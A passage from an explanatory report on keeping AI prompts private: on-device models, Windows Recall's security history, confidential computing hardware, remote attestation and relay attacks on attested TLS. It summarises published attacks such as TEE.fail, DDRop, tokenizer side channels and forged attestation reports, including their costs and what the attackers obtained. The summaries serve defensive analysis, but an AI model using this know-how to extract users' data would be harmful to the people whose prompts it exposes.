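Data can also leave the device by a route that the report doesn't cover. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) found that when people dictated messages to the voice assistant Siri, including WhatsApp messages, the contents went to Apple servers outside Private Cloud Compute. CyberScoop (2025) reported that this happened even when the task did not require it. Apple has since released a new Siri, so the finding may no longer apply, but it shows that running a model on the device doesn't guarantee that the user's words stay there.

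A cruder test is to turn off the phone's network connections. If a feature still works, it doesn't need a server, although it could save the text and send it later.

### Windows Recall

On-device processing protects people from the provider, but it may not protect them from other software on the device or from someone who picks up the device. This matters for Microsoft's Recall, which works locally. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets users search for anything they have seen on their computer.

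Microsoft's original design for Recall, announced in May 2024, stored the extracted text in an ordinary database file. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried stealing it with an *infostealer*, a common kind of malware that copies valuable data. He reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took over ten minutes to respond, by which time his Recall data had been stolen. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the unencrypted database. Recall's design kept the data away from Microsoft but left it in a single file that was easy to steal.

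Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the system. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design. Recall is off unless the user turns it on, and it encrypts every screenshot. It decrypts them only inside an *enclave*, an area of memory that software beneath Windows isolates from the rest of the system and from its administrators. A security chip protects the keys, and users must confirm their identity with Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, before searching. Microsoft released this version in spring 2025.

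Microsoft states that Recall does not share screenshots with the company. It words this as a promise and does not say that Recall is unable to share them. Microsoft also notes that Windows may send some diagnostic data, depending on the user's privacy settings. Still, Recall works without an internet connection, and none of its critics has reported that it uploads screenshots.

Protection from other software is weaker. The enclave has to pass screenshots to an ordinary program to display them. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes how Hagenah exploited this in 2026. Any software running under the same user's account can insert code into the display program without administrator rights, wait for the user to sign in to Recall, and then collect the decrypted screenshots and text. Hagenah considered the enclave itself sound but the display program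 poorly protected.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft in March 2026. The company closed the case in April, replying that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* argues that Recall protects data exactly as Microsoft had always said. Microsoft has a point, since its 2024 description did say that the display program was outside the enclave and untrusted, and malware running under a user's account can already read most of that user's files. But Recall adds a searchable record of things the user never chose to save. The same description said that the design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when a user signs in, which is how his tool works.

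Hagenah also reported that he could extract screenshots and read some of the accompanying information without a Windows Hello sign-in. This finding is harder to reconcile with the documentation, in which Microsoft had written that screenshots are available only after the user signs in that way.

The enclave technology has also had flaws. STAR Labs' *Windows Virtualization-Based Security (VBS) Enclave* (2026) describes one, fixed in January, that could reveal protected information to an attacker on the same machine. Rapid7 (2026) lists another, fixed in April, that could let an attacker bypass a security feature. Neither notice mentions Recall, but the enclave is part of Recall's trusted computing base.

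Someone with physical access to the computer may not need any of these techniques. Setting up Recall requires a face or fingerprint scan, but afterwards a PIN is enough. Microsoft allows this so that people don't lose their data if the sensor breaks. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* describes a reviewer who asked his girlfriend to find a particular chat on his computer. She guessed his password and found it in five minutes. When Tom's Hardware tested a preview of the redesigned version, its reviewer opened the timeline from a different computer using ordinary remote-access software.

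Recall also records people who never agreed to it. For example, it can keep a copy of a friend's disappearing message on the recipient's computer. The messaging app Signal now blocks screenshots on Windows 11 by default, using a setting meant to stop people from copying films. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) admits that this can interfere with screen readers for blind users, but says Microsoft left Signal no other option. jlund also warns that a local model with the right permissions could scan a person's files to build an advertising profile.

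Recall has a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, but it relies on guesses about what is sensitive, and testers found that it missed some. Collecting less data is more dependable. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reported that Microsoft was testing an alternative called Context Vault, which holds only what users put into it.

### Why providers still use the cloud

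The main drawback of keeping data on the device is that the model has to be small enough to fit there. A model's size is usually given in *parameters*, the numbers it learns during training. At four bits each, a common level of compression, 3 billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes. A trillion would take up 500 gigabytes, far more than the working memory of any phone or ordinary laptop. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 40 billion and still have room for other programs.

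Apple's standard on-device model in 2026 has 3 billion parameters, and a version for its most capable devices has 20 billion. These devices keep the full model in storage, which is plentiful but slow, and load only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request into working memory. Swapping parameters for every word would take too long, so the model selects a set when it processes the prompt and updates it only periodically as it generates the response.

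Google faces the same limits. Google (2026) said that Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, and that the next version would run up to four times faster and use up to 60% less battery. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) describes two sizes of that version, a smaller one that is three times faster and a larger one that gives better answers.

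These models are improving, but cloud models may be improving faster. Apple has not published results comparing its device and cloud models directly, but it asked human graders to compare each with its 2025 predecessor on text prompts. Graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter device model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. They preferred the new version of the main cloud model on 64.7% and the old one on 8.7%. If the cloud model was already ahead in 2025, the gap has probably widened. Apple's strongest cloud model improved overall satisfaction by roughly another 10%.

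Google recommends on-device models for narrow jobs such as rephrasing, proofreading and summarising. Apple sends complex reasoning and agentic work to its strongest cloud model. Some people can't run even a small model. The journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) is meant to work entirely on the user's computer, but the company also offers the same model as a cloud service because some customers' computers are too old to run it.

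Private questions are often hard to answer. A model running on a phone can tidy up the wording of a letter to a doctor, but a cloud model may be much better at explaining a complicated diagnosis. To get that explanation, the user has to send the cloud model their medical details.

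## Hardware that hides data from the machine's owner

A cloud model has to work on readable text, so a user's medical details are stored unencrypted, at least temporarily, in the memory of someone else's machine.

Cloud companies usually divide a large computer into virtual machines and rent them out. The program that divides the computer, called the *hypervisor*, can normally read and change everything in a customer's virtual machine, and so can an administrator or intruder who controls it. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits. These controls are promises, and Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer, that such controls do not change the architecture.

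Confidential computing removes the hypervisor's ability to read the data. Early trusted execution environments, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program that developers had to write for the purpose. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, which can run ordinary software. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

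### How the processor keeps the operator out

AMD's chips contain a small separate processor that runs its own software. This processor generates a random encryption key for each confidential virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the chip and the memory modules. The memory controller encrypts data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it on return. The hypervisor cannot read the key, so if it copies the virtual machine's memory, it gets only scrambled data. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts its registers, which hold the values the main processor was working on.

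Encryption doesn't prevent tampering, though. Suppose a virtual machine records that an employee no longer has access to a file. A hypervisor could copy the encrypted memory before the change and restore it afterwards. The old data would still decrypt correctly, and the employee would have access again.

SEV-SNP blocks this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the page's address within that machine. The processor checks the table when the virtual machine uses a private page and when the hypervisor tries to write to one. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the virtual machine gets an error and should shut down.

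A confidential virtual machine starts in the following way:

1. The hypervisor hands the initial software to AMD's security processor, one page at a time.
2. The security processor adds each page and its address to a running hash. The final hash is the measurement, and changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order would change it.
3. If the customer has supplied a signed statement of the expected measurement, the security processor compares the two and refuses to start the machine if they differ.
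4. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys and obtains a signed report that ties its public key to the measurement.
5. The customer's device checks the report, as the next section explains, and encrypts the prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it.

The measurement covers only what the machine loads at startup. If the machine later fetches a program from a disk or the internet, the original software has to check that program. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time, which encryption cannot prevent.

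### Bringing in the GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. The main processor's encryption does not cover a GPU's separate memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two solutions. A GPU can have its own protected mode, or engineers can attach an ordinary GPU as an extension of the main processor's protected environment.

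Nvidia's H100 has its own protected mode. The confidential virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU, and the two agree on a key. The virtual machine encrypts the prompt with this key and sends it to the GPU, which decrypts it internally. The GPU also turns off debugging features that could reveal its memory.

Inside the H100 GPU, the prompt and the model are in plaintext. The H100 encrypts its incoming and outgoing traffic, but it protects its memory by blocking access, not by encryption. This memory shares a package with the GPU, so it is harder to tap than the removable modules that the main processor uses. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source system built on TDX and the H100, incorrectly describes the GPU's memory as encrypted.

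Plaintext also exists in the main processor's caches and registers, and anywhere the protected software sends it. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) gives the example of someone who runs a personal AI assistant in a protected environment at Amazon. The assistant sends its prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Amazon cannot read them, but Anthropic receives them all, even though the hardware has worked as designed.

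The table compares the three products. A *side channel* is an indirect clue to what a program is doing, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Nvidia H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | The virtual machine's memory and saved registers | The virtual machine's memory and saved registers | Traffic between the main processor and the GPU |
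| Protected against tampering | Memory and its address mappings, against the hypervisor | Memory and its address mappings, against the hypervisor | The same traffic, and the GPU's firmware |
| Excluded | Physical attacks, many side channels, shutdown by the operator | Physical attacks, many side channels, shutdown by the operator | Physical attacks, shutdown by the operator, failures of the main processor's protection |

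### What it costs in speed

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues measured how much this protection slows language models. When they ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors without a GPU, it reduced the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) produced per second by less than 10% and increased the delay by less than 20%. On an H100 GPU, it reduced output by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as they gave the GPU longer prompts and more requests at once. The slowdown is small because the GPU computes on unencrypted data at its normal speed, and most of the extra work is in moving data in and out.

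A private service also has to check reports and encrypt each request. *OpenPcc* measured this work separately, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it added less than 10% to the time the GPU spent on the model's calculations. Checking reports added a few milliseconds per request, provided the service reused each result for a while. These figures exclude the overhead of the protected hardware, which a provider would also incur.

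The largest models need many GPUs, so the protection also has to cover the connections between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside the scope of their design. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of the overhead of protecting one with a trillion.

### Everything that has to work

The trusted computing base of a confidential virtual machine includes:

- **The chip makers.** AMD or Intel must have built the processor without a back door and kept its root signing keys secret. Anyone with those keys could sign a report for a machine that does not exist. If the service uses a GPU, its maker must meet the same conditions.
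- **The firmware.** This is the low-level software that manages the keys, enforces the memory rules and signs the reports.
- **The software inside the virtual machine.** The hardware will faithfully protect a program that logs every prompt and emails the log to the provider.
- **Everyone who can touch the machine,** from the factory to the data centre.

The encryption methods must also be sound. Asad and colleagues argue that the list of things the customer must trust is still shorter and clearer than in an ordinary cloud, where the customer depends on the hypervisor, the management software and everyone who operates them. They concede that this hardware concentrates the customer's trust in the chip maker.

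In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with this secret can forge reports that claim any firmware version, including the newest. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. But the attacker controls the host and can reinstall the old firmware, so customers cannot rely on a report from these chips that the machine is up to date. A cautious customer would have to reject that generation of processors.

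In September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor interferes with the startup of AMD's memory protections, which lets it read and change a protected machine's memory or forge its reports.

Side channels can reveal prompts even when the encryption holds. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) attacked the *tokenizer*, the program that splits a prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each. On Intel TDX, the hypervisor can't read the memory that holds the lookup table, but it can detect which parts of the table the program reads. The table is public, so the sequence of reads reveals the words. Tokenization happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything, so GPU protection doesn't help. The researchers told Intel and several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in November 2025.

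Intel does not count this kind of side channel as a failure of TDX, so whoever writes the software must handle it. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable, but this fixes only the tokenizer. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, recovers protected data from traces left in the cache, so a provider using SEV-SNP faces different leaks.

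### The physical attacks

In October 2025, two teams published attacks on protected servers within days of each other. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue presented WireTap, and a team from Belgium and Britain presented Battering RAM. Both used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, WireTap intercepts the data passing between processor and memory, whereas Battering RAM manipulates the transfer. The interposers cost between $50 and $1,000, according to the equipment maker Keysight (2025).

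These attacks worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. Later that month, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to DDR5, which newer servers use. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) presented a smaller, cheaper DDR5 device that runs at the memory's full speed and can be installed in minutes.

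| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Affected products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (October 2025) | Physical access to the memory modules | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers | Protected data, including a key for signing reports |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | The ability to read or alter protected memory and defeat attestation |
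| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Intel keys for signing reports, and private keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief visit, then control of the hypervisor | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | On TDX, a victim's readable memory and forged reports; on AMD, interference with protected machines |

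WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted data both times, so someone watching the memory traffic can see when a value recurs and sometimes work out what it is. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Intel stopped varying the encryption this way when it expanded the protected memory to as much as a terabyte for servers.

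The DDRop attack makes the memory module ignore certain writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. AMD's SEV-SNP uses a table that stops a hypervisor from restoring an old page, but neither AMD's nor Intel's server encryption can detect when the memory module returns old data.

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's protection without breaking the GPU's own security. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and backed it with a forged Intel report. This let them run an AI application with no protection while it passed the checks for Nvidia's confidential mode.

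A firmware update cannot easily fix these problems. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it could not change the memory encryption through firmware, and in *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Software fixes have a poor record against this kind of attack. After a related attack called BadRAM in 2024, AMD and Intel began checking memory at startup. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM's interposer evades these checks by behaving normally during startup and becoming malicious later.

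### When the owner is the adversary

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same view, and neither company planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media.

This is a reasonable position for many customers. Far more people can attack a server over a network than can open its case, and the hardware still stops an intruder or a dishonest administrator who works remotely. It also suits an AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, because the company's staff cannot enter the data centre and would need the provider's help to install an interposer.

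It works much less well when the AI company owns the servers. Asad and colleagues state that the design assumes a company can be trusted to host the hardware physically but not to operate the hypervisor. A company willing to misuse its administrators' access to read prompts would probably also be willing to spend $159 and open a server.

When a company with physical access to its servers says "we cannot read your prompts", it can only mean that it cannot read them by software alone and promises not to tamper with the hardware. This is still better than an ordinary privacy policy, because a technician has to visit the machine to tamper with it, and colleagues may notice or a camera may record the visit. Tampering with thousands of servers would be hard to keep secret.

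Forged reports weaken this defence, however, because the owner may need to tamper with only one machine. If a customer's device accepts a report from any genuine Intel chip, the owner can buy a server, extract its signing key in a private laboratory and use it to forge reports for a whole data centre of unprotected machines that handle the prompts.

Owners may also be forced to give others access to their machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an interposer could get into a server, along with rogue technicians and tampering during delivery. Even if a provider could truthfully tell a court that it had no software for reading prompts, it might still have to give investigators physical access to its servers.

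RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide to security products, repeats one company's marketing claim that secure enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which is false of these server products. Another RAND report, on protecting the most dangerous AI models from theft, calls for trusted execution environments that resist physical attacks.

### Guarding and counting the machines

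The simplest response is to control who can reach the servers, with locked cages, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a machine alone. This protects against a rogue technician, but the owner employs the guards and can give them different orders. Protecting against the owner would require someone independent to control access or at least inspect the machines, and customers would have to trust that person instead.

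An inventory of approved machines deals with the stolen key more directly. Every processor has a unique identity. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it manages, and the customer's device checks that the processor named in the hardware report has such a certificate. A server in a private laboratory would fail this check even if its report came from a genuine chip. The check takes about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

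Intel offers a similar scheme for its chips, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD gives cloud companies signing keys that show which company a machine belongs to. But Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, so an inventory signed by a dishonest owner would be worthless. An independent auditor could sign the certificates instead, after inspecting the servers and sealing their cases. The auditor would have to keep checking the seals, because the certificate identifies the processor and would remain valid if somebody added an interposer later.

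Customers can also require evidence from two independent *roots of trust*, the companies or devices whose signatures ultimately support the reports. *OpenPcc* combines a report on the Intel processor with one on the Nvidia GPU, and argues that the company running a service should not also vouch for its hardware. Apple both runs its private cloud service and vouches for the hardware, although it has other safeguards.

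If two roots of trust were independent and each had a 1% chance of failing, both would fail in only one of 10,000 cases. Requiring both helps against a back door or a stolen key at one chip maker. It helps much less against an owner who has both chips in the same room. In TEE.fail, forging the Intel report was enough to make a borrowed Nvidia report look valid. The two reports have to be tied to the same machine, and that link has to hold even if either chip fails.

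Some designs use a TPM, a separate security chip that can produce its own signed evidence about the computer. Sakurai notes that obtaining this evidence takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and that TPMs have had vulnerabilities, including some that attackers can exploit without physical access.

### Cryptography without a trusted chip

Several cryptographic methods don't require trusting a chip maker, but they are far slower. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. The server never has the key, so its owner would learn nothing about the prompt by opening the case.

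*OpenPcc* puts THOR, a homomorphic encryption system that runs on a GPU, at about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, 300 tokens would take 25 minutes, compared with six seconds for a service that produces 50 tokens per second. This comparison understates the slowdown, because THOR's speed is for BERT, a model with only about 110 million parameters.

*Multi-party computation* splits the data between several servers, using random numbers to hide it much as secure aggregation does. No server can read the data from its own share, but the servers can compute on it together. Each server can do additions alone, but multiplications require the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Newer systems are faster, but *OpenPcc*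 still describes the overhead as impractical for large language models.

A *zero-knowledge proof* instead lets a provider prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the model. It doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, because the provider needs the prompt to do the calculation. Gloria Z puts the slowdown from producing the proof at several orders of magnitude. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model.

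Multi-party computation also depends on the servers' owners not combining their shares of the data. If two companies run the servers, the mathematics does not prevent them from doing this, and the user relies on each company's promise not to cooperate with the other.

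## Remote attestation and public logs: how an outsider checks

A customer can't see whether a distant server uses protected hardware. Remote attestation therefore relies on a signature made with a key that exists only inside a genuine chip, which is the only message a protected server can send that an unprotected one can't.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to send a patient's notes to a model that runs in a confidential virtual machine.

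1. The hospital's computer picks a random number, say 7391, and sends it to the server. (Real ones are long enough never to recur.)
2. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys for the session. It hashes the random number together with its public key and passes the result to the processor.
3. The processor writes a report containing this hash, the measurement of the software and the version of its own firmware. It signs the report with a private key that only this processor holds.
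4. The server sends the hospital the report, the session's public key and a chain of *certificates*, which are signed statements about who owns a key. The chain leads from the processor's key up to the chip maker's root key.
5. The hospital's computer checks the signatures, the firmware version and the measurement. It also recalculates the hash from its own random number and the public key it received.
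6. If everything matches, it encrypts the notes with that public key and sends them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Each check stops a different trick.

| Trick | Why the hospital's computer refuses |
|---|---|
| The operator replays last month's report, from when the server ran honest software | The old report covers a different random number, such as 2048 |
| The operator adds a line of code that saves every prompt | The measurement changes and is no longer on the approved list |
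| The operator reinstalls old firmware with a known flaw | The signed version number is too low |
| An intermediary substitutes its own public key so that it can read the notes | The substituted key gives a different hash from the one in the report |
| Somebody writes a report on an ordinary computer | No chain of signatures leads to the chip maker |

The measurement matters more than anything the software reports about itself. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that a modified program can keep the original's name but not its measurement.

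The firmware check needs a current reference. When Intel has to update part of its trusted computing base (TCB), it starts a process that its *Platform Security Guidance* calls TCB Recovery. Customers can then use attestation to see whether a machine has the fix. Attestation returns a status such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". Customers must choose between rejecting outdated machines, which may interrupt their service while the operator installs the update, and accepting them, which may mean sending data to a machine with a published flaw.

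The same checks can control the release of a decryption key. The hospital could store encrypted records with a cloud provider and keep the key on its own server, which would send it only to a machine whose report passes the checks. Altered software would not receive the key and so could not read the records. Nobody could skip the checks either, because the service cannot work until the machine passes them.

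These checks depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. TEE.fail demonstrated that an attacker can extract the key, and anyone who has it can forge a report that passes every check.

### From a hash to readable code

A matching measurement shows only that the server is running a program from the approved list. If the provider alone writes the list, it can add a program that saves every prompt.

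To judge a program, outsiders need its source code, the version that people can read. But the hardware measures the compiled version that the machine runs, so a provider could publish harmless source code and run something else. *Reproducible builds* let outsiders detect this. Anyone who compiles the published source with the specified tools gets the same file, byte for byte, and can calculate the measurement independently. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible because the tools insert the date or process files in a varying order.

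The messaging app Signal adopted attestation early. According to *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, Signal's apps were checking in 2017 that the server matching users' contacts was running the expected open-source code.

A reproducible build still depends on the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to certain programs and leaves no trace in their source. If everyone builds one of those programs with the same compromised compiler, their files will match and all contain the back door.

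A provider might also single out one customer by sending that customer's app a special list of approved measurements that nobody else sees. A *transparency log* makes this hard to hide, because the app accepts a measurement only with proof that it appears in a public record. The provider can add entries to this record but cannot remove them.

The proof that a log contains an entry can be very short. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it signs. In a log of eight entries, an app can confirm that one is included by combining its hash with three others to reach the signed hash. For a log of about a million entries, it needs only 20 other hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the final hash, and anyone who had kept the earlier hash could detect it.

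A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to the targeted customer. To prevent this, independent witnesses can compare the signed hashes that different people receive.

A log also records software whether it is good or bad. It deters a provider only if somebody examines the entries, and a hash without source code gives them almost nothing to examine. Even a diligent reader may not find a problem until customers have already sent their prompts.

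Attestation proves which code is running, but people still have to determine what that code does. Suppose a hospital's AI service has an overlooked bug that copies part of each prompt into an unencrypted error log. The source is public, the build is reproducible and the measurement is in the transparency log, so every check passes even though patients' notes are leaking.

The measurement may also not cover all of the code. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wants providers to let customers attest the entire trusted computing base. It advises customers to adopt confidential computing only if the expected security benefits exceed the development costs.

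### Relay attacks on attested connections

Customers usually connect to a server through TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. TLS begins with a *handshake*, in which the two computers agree on secret keys. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report, and its designers have to decide when to send it and what it should cover.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) put the information tying the report to the connection in the server's certificate, partly to minimise changes to existing TLS software. The paper warned of *relay attacks*, in which a compromised computer presents another machine's evidence as its own. A talk at FOSDEM (2026), a software conference in Brussels, explained that an attacker can also replay evidence prepared before the connection begins. Many later designs therefore send a fresh report during the handshake.

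Work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden shows that these designs are vulnerable too. He presented it in July 2026 at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to examine seven ways of binding a report to a connection. None of the seven prevented relay attacks.

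| What the report covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The customer's random number from the TLS handshake | Meta's AI service, according to the July talk |
| A separate random number for attestation | – |
| An "early exporter", a value calculated from the opening of the handshake | – |
| The server's public key | – |
| The attestation number and the early exporter | – |
| The attestation number and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification |
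| The attestation number, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

If the report covers only the customer's random number, an impostor can forward that number to a genuine machine and pass the machine's genuine report back to the customer. The attack works because nothing in the report identifies the computer at the other end of the customer's connection.

The hospital's checks are stronger because they cover both a random number and the server's public key. They stop an impostor who doesn't have the matching private key, but not one who has a copy. An impostor could get a copy through a software bug, or from whoever supplied the key if the machine did not create its own. The machine might also generate a key that an attacker can guess. Some AMD processors had a flaw that could make them return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success.

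A better design binds the report to a secret that exists only for one connection. In a common method for agreeing on such a secret, called Diffie–Hellman, each side raises a shared number to a private power and sends the remainder after dividing by a shared prime. Take 5 as the number and 23 as the prime:

- The hospital's private power is 6, so it sends 8, the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23.
- The impostor's is 3, so it sends 10.
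- The genuine machine's is 15, so it sends 19.

Each side then raises the number it received to its own private power and again takes the remainder. The hospital and the impostor both get 6. On their separate connection, the impostor and the genuine machine both get 5. A report bound to 5 does not match the hospital's 6, so the hospital refuses to continue, even if the impostor has stolen the machine's identity key. Real systems use much larger numbers or an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves.

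*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a variation that binds the report to the number the server sends, 19 in the example, after checking that the number belongs to an active connection inside the protected machine. The impostor sent 10, so the report would not match.

Sardar and colleagues want an even stronger link, to the key that encrypts the customer's data. The two computers derive that key from the whole exchange up to the server's final handshake message. A report sent earlier in the handshake cannot cover later messages, so they recommend attesting after the handshake. The customer must then wait for the report before sending the prompt.

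### How serious the flaw is, and who has fixed it

The flaw's best-known entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is CVE-2026-33697, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. It covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker first needs the machine's temporary private key, which would take physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, reply in effect that faulty key generation can expose the key without physical access.

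They also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, since the flaw's severity score is higher than those of several hardware attacks. This comparison exaggerates the difference. TEE.fail, for instance, has no score, and chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research broke one way of tying attestation to a connection and left the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software and promotes its own design as the fix, but the distinction is correct. Unlike the memory attacks, this problem can therefore be fixed in software.

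Cocos AI changed its design. According to Oina and Miladinovic's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, the new version binds the attestation report to the keys used during the handshake, one level below what Sardar's team considers necessary. In August Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1 for severity. In September another company, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta service as Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

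The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July, and one affected draft standard was withdrawn the next day. The IETF's working group on attested connections, SEAT, is incorporating formal verification into its standards, SC Media reports. But by late September it had adopted only a document on goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. It had not adopted either of two rival protocols, one that attests during the handshake and one that attests afterwards.

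Sardar has an interest in the outcome, since he presented the proposal for attesting afterwards at an IETF (2026) meeting in March. But the team published its models and other IETF participants have reproduced the results, so the case against the older designs doesn't depend on his word.

*Diversion attacks*, which send the customer to a different machine, remain possible even after relay attacks are fixed. That machine may be running exactly the approved software, and its report can be entirely accurate, because standard reports don't include the machine's location (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025). Sakurai considers diversion a threat only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically reach, so his certificates identify the organisation that manages each processor. *Proof of Cloud* suggests a second signature from the data centre's owner, assuming that a cloud company would not risk its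 reputation by tampering with servers. This assumption is much weaker if the AI company owns the data centre.

### Signatures and the December 2026 statement

Attestation also requires that nobody can calculate a private signing key from its public key. Intel's newer SGX products support only attestation based on ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and Intel shut down the service for its older scheme in April 2025. AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 also sign their reports with ECDSA.

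In ECDSA, the private key is a large number *d*, and the public key is the point *dG*, obtained by adding a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve to itself *d* times. A computer can calculate *dG* from *d* in a fraction of a second, but there is no publicly known way to recover *d* from *dG* in a practical time with today's machines. A large quantum computer could do so. Anyone who recovered *d* could copy an approved measurement into a report for an unprotected server and sign it. Published source code and a transparency log would not expose the forgery, because the report would name software that is on the approved list.

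The US standards agency NIST has published *post-quantum* cryptographic schemes, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), which describes a study by the research organisation MITRE, reports that replacements for key exchange are already shipping but replacements for signatures lag behind.

This order makes some sense because someone who records an encrypted prompt today can decrypt it years later if the key exchange fails, whereas a forger has to be able to fake a report when the customer checks it. But signatures may take longer to replace. A provider can change its TLS software itself, but it needs the chip maker to change how the processor signs reports, and older processors may never get the new scheme. The new signatures are also larger, at 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature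 scheme, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA.

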